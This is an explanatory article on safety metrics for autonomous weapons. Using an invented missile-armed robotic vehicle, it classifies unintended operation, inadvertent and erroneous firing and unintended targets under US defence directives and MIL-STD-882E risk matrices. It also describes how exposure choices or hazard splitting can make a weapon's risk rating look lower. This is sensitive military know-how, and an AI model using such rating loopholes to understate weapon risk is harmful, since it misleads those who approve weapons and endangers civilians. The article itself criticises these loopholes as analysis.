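# Safety metrics for autonomous weapons: unintended operation, inadvertent firing and unintended targets

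## How a weapon is armed and fired, and what a safety metric measures

Safety metrics for autonomous weapons are numbers that engineers and military authorities use to limit how often a weapon may do unintended harm, and to check whether it stays within that limit. An autonomous weapon can pick a target and attack it by itself once someone has switched it on. It can go wrong by doing something nobody commanded, by firing when nobody meant it to, or by firing as intended at the wrong person or object. Each of these failures needs its own count and limit, and each changes when software takes over work that a soldier used to do. Most public documents on the subject are American.

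An invented armed robotic vehicle will illustrate the steps. It is a tracked machine the size of a small car, with cameras, a turret that carries four guided missiles, and a radio link to an operator a few kilometres away. It can run semi-autonomously, with the operator choosing the targets, or autonomously, with the software choosing them. Real machines of roughly this kind exist, such as the US Army's "Project Origin" surrogate for a Robotic Combat Vehicle, which Breaking Defense has pictured in a live-fire exercise in 2021.

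### From power-up to safe state

An engagement by this vehicle has ten steps. The crew powers it up and loads the missiles. The sensors detect an object that might be a target, and a person or a program selects it for attack. The remaining steps are arming, the fire command, the launch, the missile's flight past safe separation, the impact, and the vehicle's return to a safe state.

Much of the safety comes from keeping these steps separate and in order. The fullest public advice on doing this is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of principles for military robots. It starts from the premise that a crew should treat the vehicle as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state, so both the drive and the weapon should be off at power-up. The weapon should be loaded and energized as late in the operation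 as possible, because people nearby are at risk for as long as it is live.

Arming a weapon makes it able to function, and is a separate act from firing it. The Department recommends two messages, one to arm and one to fire, each requiring a separate deliberate action by whoever controls the vehicle. The vehicle should act on them only if they arrive in the right order, so accidentally pressing the fire button alone does nothing. The two messages should also not both originate aboard the vehicle. This is easy to arrange when a human controls the vehicle from a remote console, but much harder when the controller is software on board.

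A second arming happens inside the missile after launch. The fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, should keep the warhead from exploding until the missile has passed safe separation, the distance beyond which an explosion no longer endangers the launching force. A launcher that fires without a command and a fuze that arms too early are different faults, and engineers set a separate numerical limit for each.

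After the impact, the vehicle has to return to a safe state. It should also do so when the operator aborts, when a safety-critical part fails, or when the radio link stays down longer than a preset time. A weapon that received the fire command but stayed on the vehicle is harder to deal with. The Department gives the example of a drone that tries to release a weapon, fails, and has to return with it. The design should let the crew make that weapon safe on the ground.

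Whether a vehicle is "safe" depends on what it is doing. The main text of the 2021 guide defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode of operation. "Weapons armed" is therefore unsafe during transport but safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The guide's glossary has a stricter definition, which requires that a system in a safe state can do no harm to humans or anything else. An armed vehicle facing its target is safe only under the first definition. Only that definition is much use for counting departures from safety, because the second would include every intended engagement. Using the first definition requires recording the vehicle's mode as well as its state.

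### Who performs each step

The usual terms for dividing this work between people and software come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let the operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares semi-autonomous systems to today's precision-guided weapons.

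A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, and autonomous if software does. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, and even time the shot. But the operator must have selected a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular column of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. If an operator sends a vehicle out to attack any tank of a given model in the next valley, the software selects the targets and the vehicle is operating autonomously.

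"Remotely operated" instead describes a platform that an operator actively controls from elsewhere, and such a platform may well carry a semi-autonomous missile. The table shows one way to divide the steps in the invented vehicle.

| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power up and load | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Detect a target | Operator, on video | Software | Software | Software |
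| Select the target | Operator | Operator | Software; operator can stop it | Software |
| Arm | Operator | Operator | Software; operator can stop it | Software |
| Give the fire command | Operator | Operator, or software timing the shot | Software; operator can stop it | Software |
| Launch, safe separation, impact | Launcher and missile | Launcher and missile | Launcher and missile | Launcher and missile |
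| Return to a safe state | Operator, or automatic after a fault | Operator, or automatic after a fault | Software or operator | Software |

People still have a role in the fully autonomous version, shown in the last column. Under the 2021 guide, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of the control entity under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand, such as a place or a time. The control entity is the person or software with authority to command the system at that moment. In the remotely operated version, a firing is inadvertent if nobody with authority gave the command. In the fully autonomous version, nobody ever gives that command, so a firing can be judged inadvertent only against the preset criteria, and vague criteria make the count of inadvertent firings imprecise.

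When the Department decides whether a vehicle needs special approval, it treats a vehicle that can switch between modes as autonomous, even if its users mostly run it semi-autonomously.

The 2023 definitions may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. How much should change is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the definition treat software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for the invented vehicle if its target list came from a computer at headquarters. A wrong entry on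 the list would then be a weapon system error, whereas under the current definition it could be attributed to bad information.

### Three events among five mishaps

If the turret swings round without a valid command while a mechanic is standing beside it, that is unintended system operation, even if the launcher is empty. If a short circuit launches a missile when nobody in authority has ordered it and no preset criterion has been met, that is an inadvertent firing. If selection, arming and launch all go as commanded but the supposed enemy truck is an ambulance, the vehicle has fired on an unintended target. The directive's wider term, unintended engagement, also covers unacceptable collateral damage, so wrecking an ambulance beside a real enemy truck can count as well. Some cases are hard to classify, but the distinction between these events is usually clear enough to use.

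The Department of Defense lists all three among five example mishaps in the 2021 guide. The other two are vehicle collision and damage to the system by its own weapon. For instance, a vehicle with the wrong no-fire zone in its memory may shoot into its own structure. The list is not exhaustive, and its order is random.

The list was longer in 2007, when the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* had nine "top level mishaps", each grouping hazards with different causes but the same outcome. By 2021, four of the nine were gone: personnel injury, equipment damage, environmental damage and vehicle loss. These are harms, while most of the remaining entries describe what the system did. The shorter list is better for counting, because under the old one an inadvertent firing that injured a soldier could have been counted under either of two entries. The first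 entry also became broader, changing from abnormal "mobility operation" to abnormal operation of the system in general, which covers the turret as well as the tracks.

### Mishap, hazard and failure

The Department defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintended death, injury, illness, damage or loss. Strictly, a turret that swings unintentionally but causes no harm or damage is not a mishap, although unintended operation is on the list of mishaps. A sensible record would still include it, because a swing that injures a mechanic may have the same cause, and waiting for injuries to reveal that cause is slow and harms people.

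A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, such as a live missile in a launcher whose firing circuit has power. Engineers usually use "failure" only when a part or program does not do what its specification requires, as when that circuit shorts. If the short launches the missile and the launch burns a crew member, that is the mishap. The Department recommends keeping power away from the firing circuit until the last moment so that such a short does not launch the missile.

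A failure does not always lead to a mishap. The 2021 guide gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the fault and went into its preset safe state, which was to circle until the fuel ran out. The Department suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

A mishap can also happen without a failure. In 2007 the Department of Defense described a weapon that, without direct human control, reaches a target that is no longer hostile, when a person could have noticed the change and held fire. The weapon could kill someone the commander would have spared even if every sensor, fuze and line of code met its specification, and a tester looking for broken parts would find none.

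The Department of Defense partly closed this gap in its 2023 directive by defining failure more broadly, as any inability of the system to perform "as intended or designed". The possible causes range from coding errors and jamming to human error and unanticipated battlefield situations. A broad definition is reasonable for a policy, but it means that one vehicle can have two very different failure rates. A manufacturer may report a very low rate of component failures, yet that rate may cover almost none of the failures the directive describes.

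### The four parts of a metric

A usable safety metric needs an event to count, a measure of exposure to divide the count by, a limit on the resulting rate, and a level of confidence with which the evidence shows that the weapon meets the limit.

Suppose an army runs a fleet of the invented vehicles for a year and records two inadvertent firings. The fleet spent 10,000 hours under power and went on 500 missions, and the crews loaded four missiles for each mission, or 2,000 missiles in total. The rate of inadvertent firing is then one per 5,000 powered hours, one per 250 missions, or one per 1,000 missiles loaded. If the fleet launched only 50 missiles, one launch in 25 was an accident. All four figures are correct. A commander about to send out a vehicle probably cares most about the rate per mission, while the manufacturer would probably prefer to publish the rate per powered hour.

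The choice of exposure can also make a weapon look safer than it is. Suppose a second army leaves its vehicles switched on for long spells of guard duty, 100,000 hours in the year, and has the same two firings in the same 500 missions. Its hourly rate is ten times lower, but its missions are no safer. Powered hours also include time when the launcher is empty and cannot fire a missile. If the first fleet had missiles aboard for only 1,000 of its 10,000 hours, the rate that matters to people standing near a loaded vehicle is one firing per 500 hours. Crews who load late have fewer accidents because the missiles are aboard for less time, but the rate per loaded hour does not change.

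The exposure used as the denominator of each rate should therefore match the steps at which the event can happen. Powered hours suit unintended system operation, loaded hours or rounds suit inadvertent firing, and objects examined or engagements suit unintended targets. Because the denominators differ, nobody can simply add the three rates into one safety score.

The limit cannot sensibly be zero for a weapon that people intend to use, since a vehicle can meet a limit of zero unintended targets by never firing. The Department acknowledges this in its 2023 directive, which defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but gives no number for what is acceptable.

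People most often leave out the confidence level. Suppose the limit is one inadvertent firing per 2,000 powered hours, which allows five in the first fleet's 10,000 hours. The fleet had only two, but it may have been lucky. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, and the firings were independent of one another, there would still be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer in a year. An authority that wants 95 percent confidence accepts a chance of only one in twenty, so it would need more evidence before passing this fleet. At that level of confidence, it could not rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 per 10,000 hours, or roughly one per 1,600.

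## Telling the three kinds of event apart

Someone has to classify the events before anyone can calculate a rate, and this can be hard after an accident. For example, the log may show a fire command that nobody remembers giving. Two questions settle most cases. The first is whether a person with authority, or a valid preset criterion, called for what the machine did. The second is whether the commander meant to strike the object that the weapon hit.

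| | Weapon hit an object the commander meant to strike | Weapon hit something else | Weapon fired but hit nothing | Weapon did not fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for the action | Intended engagement | Unintended target | A miss, or a shot at something that was not there | Normal operation |
| No authority | Inadvertent firing | Inadvertent firing and unintended target | Inadvertent firing | Unintended system operation |

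Strictly, every inadvertent firing is also an unintended system operation, because no valid command called for it. Record keepers should enter it only once, as an inadvertent firing, to avoid counting it twice. An inadvertent firing that kills a bystander needs two entries, one for the launch and one for the person hit. But it should not count toward the target identification error rate, because it isn't evidence of how well the vehicle identifies targets.

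### What counts as authority

In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense set three conditions for a valid command: it comes from an authorized source, it arrives exactly as sent, and the system can execute it. A command can meet all three and still be a bad one. In one of the Department's examples, a vehicle drives off a cliff because its controller told it to. Losing the vehicle this way is not unintended system operation, because the command was valid.

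The three conditions also do not cover whether anyone meant to send the command. Suppose the operator has armed the hypothetical robotic vehicle and then knocks the fire button with an elbow. The signal comes from the right console, arrives intact and is executable, so it meets all three conditions. Yet elsewhere in the same guide, the Department of Defense expects a good design to keep accidental contact with a fire control from firing the weapon. The conditions work well against garbled or hostile signals, but a safety record should also require that somebody gave the command deliberately.

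An order to fire also needs a time limit. The Department of Defense describes a drone that loses its radio link after being ordered to fire, then turns for home as instructed. When the link comes back, the drone might carry out the old order. The Department suggests that arm and fire commands should expire after a set period. If the drone fires after that, the firing is inadvertent because no current order covers it.

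When an operator presets the criteria for attack, it is better to judge whether a firing was authorized by what the sensors and software reported at the time, and whether the target was intended by what was really there. Suppose the operator has authorized attacks on enemy trucks, and the software mistakes an ambulance for one. The ambulance is an unintended target, but the firing was not inadvertent, because the software reported a match. It would have been inadvertent if a software fault had caused the weapon to skip the check against the criteria. If authorization depended on what was really there, every misidentification would also count as an inadvertent firing, and a poor classifier would make the launcher look faulty.

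### The directive's "unintended engagement"

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for force used on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. The definition depends on whether the target was intended and does not consider whether the force was authorized. The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic weapons, so dazzling the wrong driver with a laser would count as an unintended engagement.

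Only people's intentions count when classifying an event. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots". Under the Department's 2021 guide, however, the control entity may be software, so software can authorize a shot but cannot supply the intention behind it.

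The word "or" is ambiguous when a commander and an operator disagree. Suppose the commander has put a bridge off limits and the operator destroys it anyway. The bridge was an intended target if one person's intention is enough, but this was an unintended engagement if both have to intend it. Both probably have to, since the Department of Defense elsewhere requires engagements to be consistent with "commander and operator intentions". It would also be odd if an operator could turn a forbidden target into an intended one by disobeying.

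The definition also includes "unacceptable levels" of collateral damage, which is harm to people or things that nobody aimed at. The Department of Defense names three limits: the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and the commander's intent. Damage presumably counts if it exceeds any one of these, although a lawyer could read the sentence as requiring it to exceed all three.

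Suppose a missile destroys an enemy rocket launcher and also kills two people in the next house. If the commander accepted that risk, and the law and the rules of engagement allowed it, the deaths do not count as an unintended engagement, even though nobody wanted them. If the rules had allowed no civilian deaths in that district, the same deaths would have counted as one. Two armies with identical weapons can therefore report different rates, so a rate that includes collateral damage is hard to interpret unless the army also publishes the rules that were in force.

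If a short circuit launches a missile into an empty firing range, nobody has used force against a person or object, so there is no unintended engagement. There is also no unintended engagement if the missile happens to destroy an enemy tank that the commander wanted destroyed. Both launches are still inadvertent firings and fit the directive's broad definition of failure.

Inadvertent firings that endanger no one belong in a safety record because where the missile went was a matter of luck. The fleet in the earlier example had two inadvertent firings in a year. If a launcher points towards people 5 percent of the time, there is about a 90 percent chance that neither firing would have endangered anyone. An authority that counted only unintended engagements would then record no incidents that year, even though the vehicles still had the fault.

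### Inadvertent and erroneous firing

The American guides also list "erroneous firing". The Department of Defense's 2007 guide lists inadvertent firing, erroneous firing and erroneous target discrimination as separate safety concerns. The 2021 guide lists the same three, as does *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), a US Army talk at a conference on fuzes. None of the three documents defines any of these terms.

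This was a known weakness. Fornoff put "diverging and missing definitions" first among six critical gaps in safety guidance, and reported that the problem with terminology was bigger than expected. The 2021 guide came out of that work, but its glossary still doesn't define inadvertent or erroneous firing. The lists of mishaps in both guides include inadvertent firing and unintended targets but not erroneous firing, so a programme that has an erroneous firing must decide for itself where to list it.

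The Department of Defense's use of these words helps only a little in telling the events apart. In the 2007 guide, "inadvertent" describes accidental contact with a fire control when nobody has decided to fire. But the Department also writes of an "inadvertent release of energy" by a defensive system that detects a false radar image, even though that system may have been following its targeting process as designed, using bad information. "Erroneous" is no clearer, because the glossary explains operator error as an "inadvertent action" that could defeat a safeguard. In 2021 the Department mixed the categories again when it said one precept was meant to prevent "inadvertent firing or release of weapons onto an unintended target".

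A workable way to tell these events apart is to ask whether the firing was authorized. A firing is inadvertent if it was unauthorized, and erroneous if it was authorized but based on a mistake. If the mistake was about the target, the event is counted under unintended targets.

The operator can also be mistaken about the weapon. In a Department of Defense example, an operator fires a machine gun believing that the smoke grenade is selected. The operator deliberately gave a valid command and the vehicle executed it, but nobody intended to fire the machine gun. If the bullets hit no one, the event is not unintended operation, inadvertent firing or an unintended target, so it will go unrecorded unless erroneous firings are counted separately.

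Under this distinction, a shot at a false radar image is erroneous if the crew had switched on an automatic mode and the image met that mode's criteria, but inadvertent if the system had no authority to fire at that moment. The Department does not specify which kind it meant.

Erroneous target discrimination is better treated as a cause than an outcome, because it does not always lead to a shot. The Department of Defense gives the example of a controller who mistakenly asks permission to fire on friendly forces. The commander recognizes them and refuses. This is a near miss and worth recording, even though no mishap occurred.

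### Ten cases

The table applies these definitions to the invented vehicle. Its last column shows whether each event would also be an unintended engagement under the directive.

| Case | Category | Reason | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turret swings round by itself but does not fire | Unintended system operation | No valid command called for the movement | No |
| The operator bumps the fire control, and the missile hits an enemy tank on the target list | Inadvertent firing | Nobody meant to give the command | No |
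| A short circuit launches a missile into an empty range | Inadvertent firing | There was no command | No |
| The vehicle acts on an expired fire command and hits a bus that has since arrived | Inadvertent firing and unintended target | The authority had run out, and nobody meant to hit a bus | Yes |
| An enemy hacker takes control and fires at the vehicle's own side | Inadvertent firing and unintended target | The command came from an unauthorized source | Yes |
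| The classifier takes an ambulance for an enemy truck | Unintended target | The software applied the criteria, but to the wrong object | Yes |
| The vehicle destroys an inflatable decoy tank | Unintended target | The commander meant to hit real tanks | Yes, read literally |
| A false enemy signal makes the vehicle fire at empty ground | Erroneous firing | The signal met the criteria, but nothing was there | No, unless the missile hits something |
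| The software marks a tractor as a rocket launcher, and the operator approves it | Unintended target | The operator had authority but was wrong about the object | Yes |
| A bulldozer that nobody foresaw meets the preset criteria for tanks | Disputed | The answer depends on what "intended" means | Disputed |

A shot that a hacker fires on purpose counts as "inadvertent" because nobody with authority ordered it, though the word fits awkwardly. The decoy is in the same category as the ambulance, but hitting it hurts no one and only wastes a missile. The Department of Defense lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, so they belong in the record. It would be sensible for an army to report strikes on decoys separately, because an enemy that used many decoys could otherwise make a weapon look more dangerous to civilians than it is.

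The tractor was an unintended target because the operator meant to hit a rocket launcher. In one sense the operator did intend to hit the tractor, having looked at it on the screen and approved the attack. But a target is intended only if it fits the description of what the operator meant to hit. If approval were enough, no target that an operator approved could be unintended. The Department of Defense cannot mean this, because it includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the failures that can lead to unintended engagements.

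### When an operator authorizes a class of targets

The bulldozer is harder to classify because it fits the description. The same problem can arise whenever an operator authorizes a class of targets, such as a model of tank, and leaves the software to find individual targets.

A class of this sort is not a "specific target group" under the directive. Scharre considers the definition of that term the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because the term had caused much confusion about how autonomous a weapon could be. The difference also matters for intention, because an operator can look over a particular column of tanks before approving an attack on it, but can't look over every member of a class when some may not have reached the battlefield yet.

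The practice of authorizing a class of targets dates from 2007 or earlier. That year the Department of Defense described a Navy weapon system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once the crew switches this mode on, the system picks out air contacts that meet certain threat criteria, declares them targets and engages them without further human input.

Suppose a commander wants to stop an armoured attack through a valley. The operator authorizes five of the invented vehicles to attack any large tracked vehicle that enters the valley that night. By morning they have fired all 20 of their missiles, each at a different object. The number of unintended targets depends on whether an intended target is one that meets the written criteria or one that fits the commander's purpose.

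| Object attacked | Number | Unintended, by the written criteria | Unintended, by the commander's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks taking part in the attack | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy tanks whose crews were surrendering | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Captured tank driven by allied troops | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Civilian bulldozer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buses that the software took for tracked vehicles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy rocket launcher on wheels that the software took for a tracked vehicle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
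| Total | 20 | 3 (15 percent) | 6 (30 percent) |

The reasons for using the written criteria are mostly practical. They exist before the shot, so a manufacturer can build to them, a tester can test against them, and nobody can change them after seeing the result. They also have some support in the 2021 guide, where the Department of Defense recommends that software engage only targets that an authorized human has "predefined". The bulldozer literally fit the operator's definition.

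The draft that Fornoff presented required the operator to establish the criteria, but the final guide lets the operator instead verify criteria that came from elsewhere. Those criteria are less likely to capture everything the operator had in mind.

Worse, broad criteria improve the score. If the operator had authorized attacks on "any vehicle", all 20 objects would have qualified, and the count of unintended targets would have been zero even though the same people would have died.

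Judging by purpose means asking whether the commander would have wanted the attack, knowing what the object was. This fits the directive better, because the Department of Defense defines unintended engagement by what people intended and does not mention criteria. It also defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group. An operator who authorizes a class has therefore not selected any target, and it is hard to argue that the operator intended each one. The Department lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and the bulldozer fits that description.

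The directive's review process supports the same reading. Before formal development of most autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent. Scharre calls this an important addition because much of the concern about these weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. If meeting the criteria were enough to make the bulldozer an intended target, the requirement would do little to protect it.

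This approach depends on the commander's purpose, which is hard to establish. The commander may never have thought about bulldozers, and an answer given the next morning is partly a guess influenced by what happened. A commander under investigation also has a reason to call a bad result unintended. Writing down the purpose and what the vehicles should spare before the mission would help, as would having officers from outside the unit judge each object, though some disagreement would remain.

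For counting harm, the commander's purpose is the better standard, because a vague order should not make a weapon look safer. The count by written criteria is still useful, because comparing the two shows whether to fix the classifier or the criteria. The buses and the rocket launcher were classification errors. With the surrendering crews, the captured tank and the bulldozer, the software applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were poor. A perfect classifier would have cut the count by written criteria from three to zero, but the count by purpose only from six to four.

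## Unintended system operation: risk levels, software control and loss of control

American weapon programmes rate hazards of unintended system operation, such as a turret that may turn by itself, using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard applies to all kinds of military equipment and gives programmes a common scale for how bad an accident would be and how likely it is.

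The standard is still in force, with one amendment, Change 1, which the Department issued in September 2023 to add the protection of civilians. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) lists the changes, which are mainly a definition of civilian harm and a reminder to programmes to identify any requirements for limiting it. Her list does not include the risk tables. The amendment came from an action plan whose aims included having safety reviews consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch.

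A larger revision may follow. The Department's working group looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E but rejected the only viable candidate, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a 1 May supplement to its safety rules.

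### From hazard to risk level

Under the standard, engineers record each hazard, rate its severity and probability, reduce the risk, check that the reduction worked, and ask someone with authority to accept the remaining risk.

Mishaps are divided into four categories of severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day's work or do at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less severe is Negligible. Catastrophic is the highest category, so a hazard that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a platoon.

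Severity and probability together give the risk level.

| Probability level | Example bounds | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
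| Improbable (E) | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | None | None | None | None |

The probability bounds come from an appendix that is guidance only, though the mandatory text also sets Improbable at less than one in a million. The Department of Defense prefers programmes to use representative data where they have it. Otherwise they use verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for Remote.

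The risk level determines who can accept the risk, and that person must do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. According to a briefing from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, only the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army, could accept a High risk when the standard came out. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, could accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager could accept anything lower. A representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. The Department of Defense (2020) has since replaced the engineering part of its acquisition rules, but the Department of the Air Force (2023) still told one of its centres to track the risks that the component acquisition executive and programme executive officer had accepted.

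### The turret in the matrix

One hazard of the invented robotic vehicle is that its turret may swing without a valid command while someone is within reach. The swing could kill, so the severity is Catastrophic. Suppose tests suggest one uncommanded swing per 1,000 powered hours, someone is within reach 2 percent of the time, and half of the swings with someone within reach would be fatal. That gives one death per 100,000 powered hours. The matrix uses the probability of the death, which is 100 times lower than the probability of the swing.

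One death per 100,000 hours can still land in four of the five probability levels, depending on the exposure.

| Exposure | Chance of a death | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 in 6 million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| One hour | 1 in 100,000 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| One 20-hour mission | 1 in 5,000 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
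| One vehicle's life of 5,000 hours | About 1 in 20 | Probable | High | Component acquisition executive |
| The life of a fleet of 50 | About 9 in 10 | Frequent | High | Component acquisition executive |

The Department does not prescribe a measure of exposure. Its examples include the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours and miles driven, and it requires only that programmes write down the numerical definitions they use. This gives a programme manager some room to choose a measure that keeps a decision in the programme office.

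The verbal descriptions narrow the choice a little. A one in 20 chance over a vehicle's life is "unlikely, but possible", which is Remote. But the numerical bounds make it Probable, which is described as happening several times in the life of an item. The descriptions and the bounds therefore conflict if the exposure is a lifetime. They agree much better if it is a mission, so the most defensible rating for this hazard is Catastrophic and Remote (1D), which is a Serious risk.

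Suppose the engineers then add an interlock that cuts power to the turret during maintenance and prevents 99 percent of the deaths. The chance of a death per mission falls from one in 5,000 to one in 500,000, but the hazard is still Remote and still Serious. The Remote level covers a thousandfold range, so a programme can make a hazard a hundred times less likely without improving its rating in the matrix. A programme can also get a lower risk rating without making the weapon safer, by splitting one hazard into several. If three faults could each cause a fatal swing with a probability of 0.7 in a million, each is Improbable and therefore Medium when rated separately, but their combined probability of 2.1 in a million is Remote and therefore Serious. Someone has to check that a programme has not split its hazards too finely.

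A hazard that could kill stays at Medium risk or higher unless the programme eliminates it, for example by giving the vehicle a fixed launcher instead of a turret. Warnings and training cannot move a hazard to Eliminated. The Department of Defense ranks designing the hazard out as the best way to reduce risk, followed by safer design, engineered safeguards such as the interlock, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic or Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone, such as a sign telling mechanics to stand clear of the turret.

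### Why software gets no failure probability

The turret might also swing because of a programming error, and the matrix is much less useful for assessing that risk. In the standard, the Department of Defense calls estimating the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and says the estimate can't be based on historical data.

Software fails differently from hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails because thousands of nearly identical switches wear out at different times under similar loads. Programs do not wear out, but if a coding error turns the turret whenever two messages arrive in the same millisecond, every vehicle in the fleet has that error from its first day. How often the turret turns by mistake depends on how often the messages coincide, which may never happen on the test range but happen twice a day in a city full of radio traffic.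 Once programmers fix the error, the vehicle has a new program with no operating history.

Operators can count how often a fleet's turrets move without a command, and the count will include movements caused by software. But it applies only to one version of the software in one kind of use, and it comes too late to help decide whether to field the vehicle.

The Department has programmes rate each software function by how much control it has over dangerous hardware, and requires more checking of functions with more control. According to NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), this part of the standard draws on a 2010 American handbook and on AOP-52, a NATO publication about software in munitions.

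There are five software control categories. Combining the category with the severity of the possible mishap gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The examples in this table are from the invented vehicle.

| Control category | What the software does | Example | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for planned detection and intervention to prevent the mishap | Fast control loop that aims the turret | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
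| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safeguards; or shows a warning that needs immediate action | Route planner with a separate emergency brake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with several independent safeguards | Program that proposes a shot for approval | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Forecast of when the turret needs a service | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
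| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and carries no safety information | Log of the crew's meal breaks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the function needs. For index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the function belongs at that level.

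A low index number reflects the harm that software could do if it were flawed, so the turret's control loop has index 1 even if it is flawless. If the programme skips some of the required work, the Department of Defense makes it record a risk, even if the software has never failed. The risk is High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for someone to accept the risk.

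When testers find a defect, an appendix suggests rating it by the safeguards that could still prevent an accident. The risk is High if the defect could lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or if no independent interlock remains. It is Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. This is cruder than a probability, but engineers can count interlocks. The count is useful only if the interlocks are independent, since three that share a power supply can all fail at once.

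The level of rigor suits ordinary software better than neural networks. An engineer can work out what a conventional turret controller will do by reading its code. A neural network's code mostly specifies how to multiply numbers, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of values learned in training. Developers could complete every code review for index 1 and still know little about how the network will act in fog.

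### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Under the Department's weapons directive, a weapon is autonomous if software selects its targets, whereas in the software table, a function is autonomous if no person or other system can catch its mistakes in time. A vehicle can meet either definition without meeting the other.

The turret's control loop, for example, may correct the aim hundreds of times a second, far too fast for anyone to step in. If no independent safeguard can catch a bad command either, the loop is in category 1, even on a remotely operated vehicle whose operator picks every target. But a program that selects targets by itself and then waits ten seconds while an independent safeguard checks the shot could be in category 2, even though the vehicle carrying it is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

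"Semi-autonomous" also has two meanings: in the directive, an operator has selected the target, and in the software table, there is time to intervene. A manufacturer could sell a fully autonomous weapon and truthfully report that it has no "autonomous" software functions. Buyers should ask which definition the manufacturer used.

### States, modes and transitions

Most unintended operation is a normal action that happens at the wrong time. For example, a turret is supposed to turn, but not while a mechanic is leaning on it. Engineers need a list of the vehicle's states and modes to define when an action is wrong.

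A mode is what the vehicle is being used for, such as transport or maintenance, and a state is the condition of its parts. An armed launcher is acceptable during an engagement but not during transport, when it may be pointing at the driver of the truck behind and arming it has no benefit to justify the risk.

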